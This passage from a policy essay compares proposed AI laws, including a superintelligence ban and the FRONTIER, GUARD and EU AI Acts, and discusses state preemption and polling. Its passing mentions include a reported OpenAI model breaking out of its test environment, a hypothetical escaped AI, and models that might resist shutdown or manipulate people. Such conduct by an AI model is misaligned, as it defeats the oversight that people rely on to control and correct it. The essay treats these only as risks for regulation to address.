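The bill affects open-weight models because it forbids possession. If a downloaded model had one of the six traits, everyone with a copy would be breaking the law. The FRONTIER Act deals with publication instead. Its U.S. House of Representatives text gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Release is a good time to reassess because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The GUARD Act doesn't address open-weight models, since a teenager with a gaming computer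 can run an open-weight companion that no company sells.

Almost nothing in the table helps authors or artists, except the EU AI Act's requirements that developers of general-purpose models have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Article 5 of the Act also bans scraping photos for face databases, but this protects the people in the photos, not the photographers.

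ControlAI's draft has a small effect on child safety because manipulating people is one of the skills it lists. A company that trained an AI companion to keep lonely children talking might be improving that skill. The draft would then treat the company as helping to build a superintelligence rather than as harming children.

These measures can concentrate power or limit it. MIRI's treaty would give American and Chinese inspectors a veto over everyone else's AI training, and the GUARD Act's fines would hurt start-ups more than OpenAI. Article 5 of the EU AI Act restrains governments by limiting police use of face recognition and banning social scoring.

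### The gap in both directions

If Congress banned superintelligence and every company obeyed, many of the harms from existing AI would remain. A hiring tool that marks down applicants over 50 would still do so, call centres could still replace their staff with chatbots, and thieves could still use cloned voices to rob people. Supporters of a ban can accept this, since nobody objects to arson laws for failing to stop burglary. The gap counts against a ban only if passing it would use up time, money or goodwill that other laws need.

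Laws against particular harms leave the more serious gap. A country could adopt the GUARD Act, all ten of the EU's bans on AI practices, a law against biased hiring tools, compulsory payment for training data, and screening of DNA orders. A laboratory there could still train a superintelligence without breaking any of these laws if it paid for its data, had no customers, and chose its staff without AI. Each law applies only when there is a victim, a product or an order for DNA, and the laboratory could finish its system before any of these existed.

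Rules on particular harms would make an AI laboratory's work a little more expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. That is one of the largest copyright settlements ever, but it is about 2% of the $64 billion that Anthropic later planned to raise by selling shares.

Such rules may still reduce extreme risk, which is why the table marks Article 5 as having an indirect effect on loss of control. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI can make other disasters more likely or harder to handle. For example, a country whose people no longer believe any official video would struggle to organise a response to a pandemic, or to an AI that had escaped. The paper proposes mechanisms like this but does not estimate how large the effects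 are. The rules could matter over decades, but they would not help much if a laboratory built an uncontrollable AI next year.

### Whether extreme risk crowds out present harms

Many critics think talk of extinction takes attention away from people AI is already hurting. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, cited in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the industry's power, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that companies use the promise of general AI to deflect questions about what they are doing now. On this view, banning superintelligence would flatter the companies by accepting their account of how powerful their products will become.

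The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of harm to society now, or a benefit, and then said how worried they were about different risks.

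People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more worried about present harms to begin with. The sample was large enough that the experiments would probably have detected a big drop in concern, so the result is good evidence that the two fears don't compete within a person, at least in the short run.

Governments differ from individuals because a minister may have room for only one AI bill a year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments weigh against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but notes that they don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also describes the opposing view of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms, a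 claim that no survey of the public could refute.

Legislatures' actions so far provide some evidence, but it is mixed. In Congress, rules on present harms have gone further than rules on superintelligence. The GUARD Act passed its committee unanimously, and on 16 September 2026 the House passed a bill about data centres' energy costs, as the Associated Press reported. The Sanders–Casar bill has made no comparable progress. In Europe, however, the 2026 amendments postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, which include hiring tools, and left its duties on the most capable models in place. Critics can fairly say that job applicants are waiting for protection while the AI Office studies loss of control. But the stated reason for the delay was the cost of compliance, so Europe might have postponed those rules even if nobody had raised the risk of extinction.

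Bengio wants one regulatory framework for all of AI's harms, with human rights at its centre. In his FAQ, he compares the choice to climate change, where nobody would ignore future sea-level rise because droughts are already happening. He also argues that the fear of extinction has helped, because it got presidents and prime ministers talking about AI regulation. That was reasonable in 2023, but the American government has since moved away from broad regulation, so the benefit hasn't lasted as well as he hoped.

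His best argument is that both kinds of harm need auditors, tests, incident reports and regulators who understand the technology. An inspector who visits a laboratory to look for dangerous abilities can also check for racial bias. Some rules also serve both purposes. Bengio would punish the counterfeiting of human identities as severely as the counterfeiting of money, which would protect people from fraud today and make it harder for a future AI to manipulate them. But some measures address only one kind of harm. Counting chips wouldn't stop a biased program from turning a woman down for a loan, and a bias audit doesn't show whether a model would resist shutdown.

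In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, published a draft of roughly this kind, the Great American AI Act, for comment. It covered catastrophic risk and much else. According to the summary from Trahan's office, employers planning a mass layoff would have had to disclose whether AI was a "substantial factor" and estimate the share of the job losses it caused. The draft would also have raised penalties for fraud committed with AI and funded people who maintain important open-source software. Each subject gave some people a reason to support the draft and others a reason to object. The most contentious part would have taken power away from the states.

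### What states could still do

*The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would forbid any state to enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Lawyers call this preemption. Development means what a developer does before making a model available, including setting the model's goals, training it and deciding whether it is safe to release. States could still regulate anything that happens from that point on and apply general laws that aren't about AI. The preemption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

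The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, replaced this with a narrower provision. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" related to catastrophic risk on what developers disclose, who audits them, and which incidents they report. Whitford (2026), in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, attributes the change to early critics who thought the draft overrode too much. The table shows how the two texts would treat some possible and existing state laws.

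| State law | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may build superintelligence | Overridden | Probably stands |
| Nobody may train a frontier model without a state licence | Overridden | Probably overridden |
| No company may offer companion chatbots to minors | Stands | Stands |
| Nobody may build a new AI data centre | Probably stands | Probably stands |
| Developers must disclose what data they trained on | Overridden | Probably stands |
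| Developers must publish safety frameworks, as in SB 53 | Probably overridden | Unclear |

The June draft would most clearly block a state **superintelligence ban**, because such a ban specifically regulates development. A state could try banning the use of superintelligence instead, since the draft leaves use to the states, but that law would take effect only once the system existed.

The July bill might let California ban superintelligence outright but not license it. The bill doesn't obviously override a flat ban, because a ban isn't a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. But its section on audits mentions any requirement that a developer obtain "certification" or "other approval" before developing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk, so California could not set up a state version of Tegmark's proposed FDA for AI. The drafters probably didn't intend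 this. A company would argue that a state ban conflicts with a federal law under which models may go ahead if their benefits outweigh the risk, and American courts sometimes strike down state laws that obstruct a federal purpose, even when the federal law doesn't list them.

**Chatbot rules** survive under both texts, because a ban on offering companion chatbots to minors applies to what a company does with a finished model. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more worried about the June draft, warning in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (2026) that it would freeze state laws protecting children, workers and consumers.

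ARI was partly right. If a state required developers to train their models to respond safely when a child mentions suicide, the June draft would override the rule, because training comes before release. But the state could get nearly the same result by forbidding companies to offer children a chatbot that responds dangerously. The July bill removes most of this problem with an explicit exception for laws that protect minors from harm when they use AI.

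A **data centre rule** is mostly about land, water and electricity, which states already regulate. Neither text mentions construction. A state ban on building AI data centres would slow the development of models, but the June draft would not override it, because the draft covers only what developers do to a model. If a state allowed construction but capped the size of training runs, the draft would override the cap. The federal government has left states more freedom over electricity. The bill that the House passed in September would only make state regulators consider a standard under which data centres pay the full cost of the new power they need.

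Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that, according to Trahan's office, the June draft would also have ended a California law that makes developers summarise their training data. Artists use such laws to find out whether a company has copied their work. The July bill covers disclosure only when it relates to catastrophic risk, so it would probably leave the California law in place.

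It is harder to tell whether SB 53 would survive the July bill, because the answer depends on what "new" means. If it means duties that states create after the bill passes, SB 53 survives. If it means duties that go beyond the federal ones, some of SB 53 may not. Congress could settle this by adding a date to the bill.

Both texts leave general laws in place, including the one that the four nonprofits and the state's attorney general rely on in the California lawsuits, a law about unfair business practices that applies to every industry. Under the June draft, a judge in San Francisco could still have frozen the development of frontier AI, although the state's legislature could not have passed a statute to do so.

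Neither text is law. The June draft was only a request for comments, and in September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as in committee. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

### Broad demands and narrow bills

In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) links the American and British bills to a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. But people support a ban for many reasons. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice could both sign the FLI Statement because signatories didn't have to agree on their reasons. The Sanders–Casar bill has the same aim and comes from the left wing of the Democratic Party.

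Some rough arithmetic shows why support tends to shrink when a demand turns into a statute. Suppose there are five separate reasons to want a ban, and 30% of politicians accept each one. If one reason is enough to sign a statement, and the reasons are independent, the share who would sign is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%.

Now suppose a bill has five main provisions, and 70% of politicians accept each one. If they vote only for a bill they accept completely, the share in favour is

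0.7^5 ≈ 17%.

Real opinions aren't independent, and politicians often vote for bills they partly dislike. Suhas Subramanyam called the FRONTIER Act "not perfect" but sponsored it because he wanted something that could pass this Congress and become law (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The real numbers would therefore be less extreme, but the direction is right. The same pattern also explains the appeal of Casar's "skinny bill" against self-improving AI, which would give Republicans fewer things to reject.

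Narrow bills have drawn more bipartisan support. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, and one of the Republicans, Erin Houchin, cited the OpenAI model that had just broken out of its test environment. The GUARD Act is even easier to support, because hardly any politician wants to defend selling AI companions to children. The danger is that the measures with the widest support are those that burden the fewest people, and an effective ban on superintelligence would cost some very rich companies a great deal of money.

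Broader overrides of state AI laws also draw more opposition, and attempts to override all such laws have united people who agree on little else. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove such an override from a budget bill. That November, 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing another, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). When the Federal Communications Commission tried to override state AI laws, attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, although only two of them were Republicans (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). Some of these officials want to protect children and others object to federal interference, but a total override threatens them all. By limiting the override to catastrophic risk, Obernolte and Trahan gave many of them much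 less to oppose. Even ARI accepted that the July bill was an improvement, though it still wanted "critical changes" (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026)).

Most opinion polls on AI ask about something other than a ban, so they are easy to misread in this debate. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Large majorities in both parties chose the rules, but someone who wanted nothing stronger than SB 53 could have given the same answer. In a Pew Research Center survey that year, 50% of respondents were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. That could include people who dislike their bank's chatbot and have never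 thought about superintelligence.

FLI's poll, in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, came closest to asking about a ban. Its question did not mention what people might have to give up. The Sanders–Casar bill could outlaw models that millions of people already use at work, and it would bind American companies even if Chinese companies did not stop. To measure how much support the bill would keep in a real campaign, pollsters should include both points in the question, because the bill's opponents will raise them.
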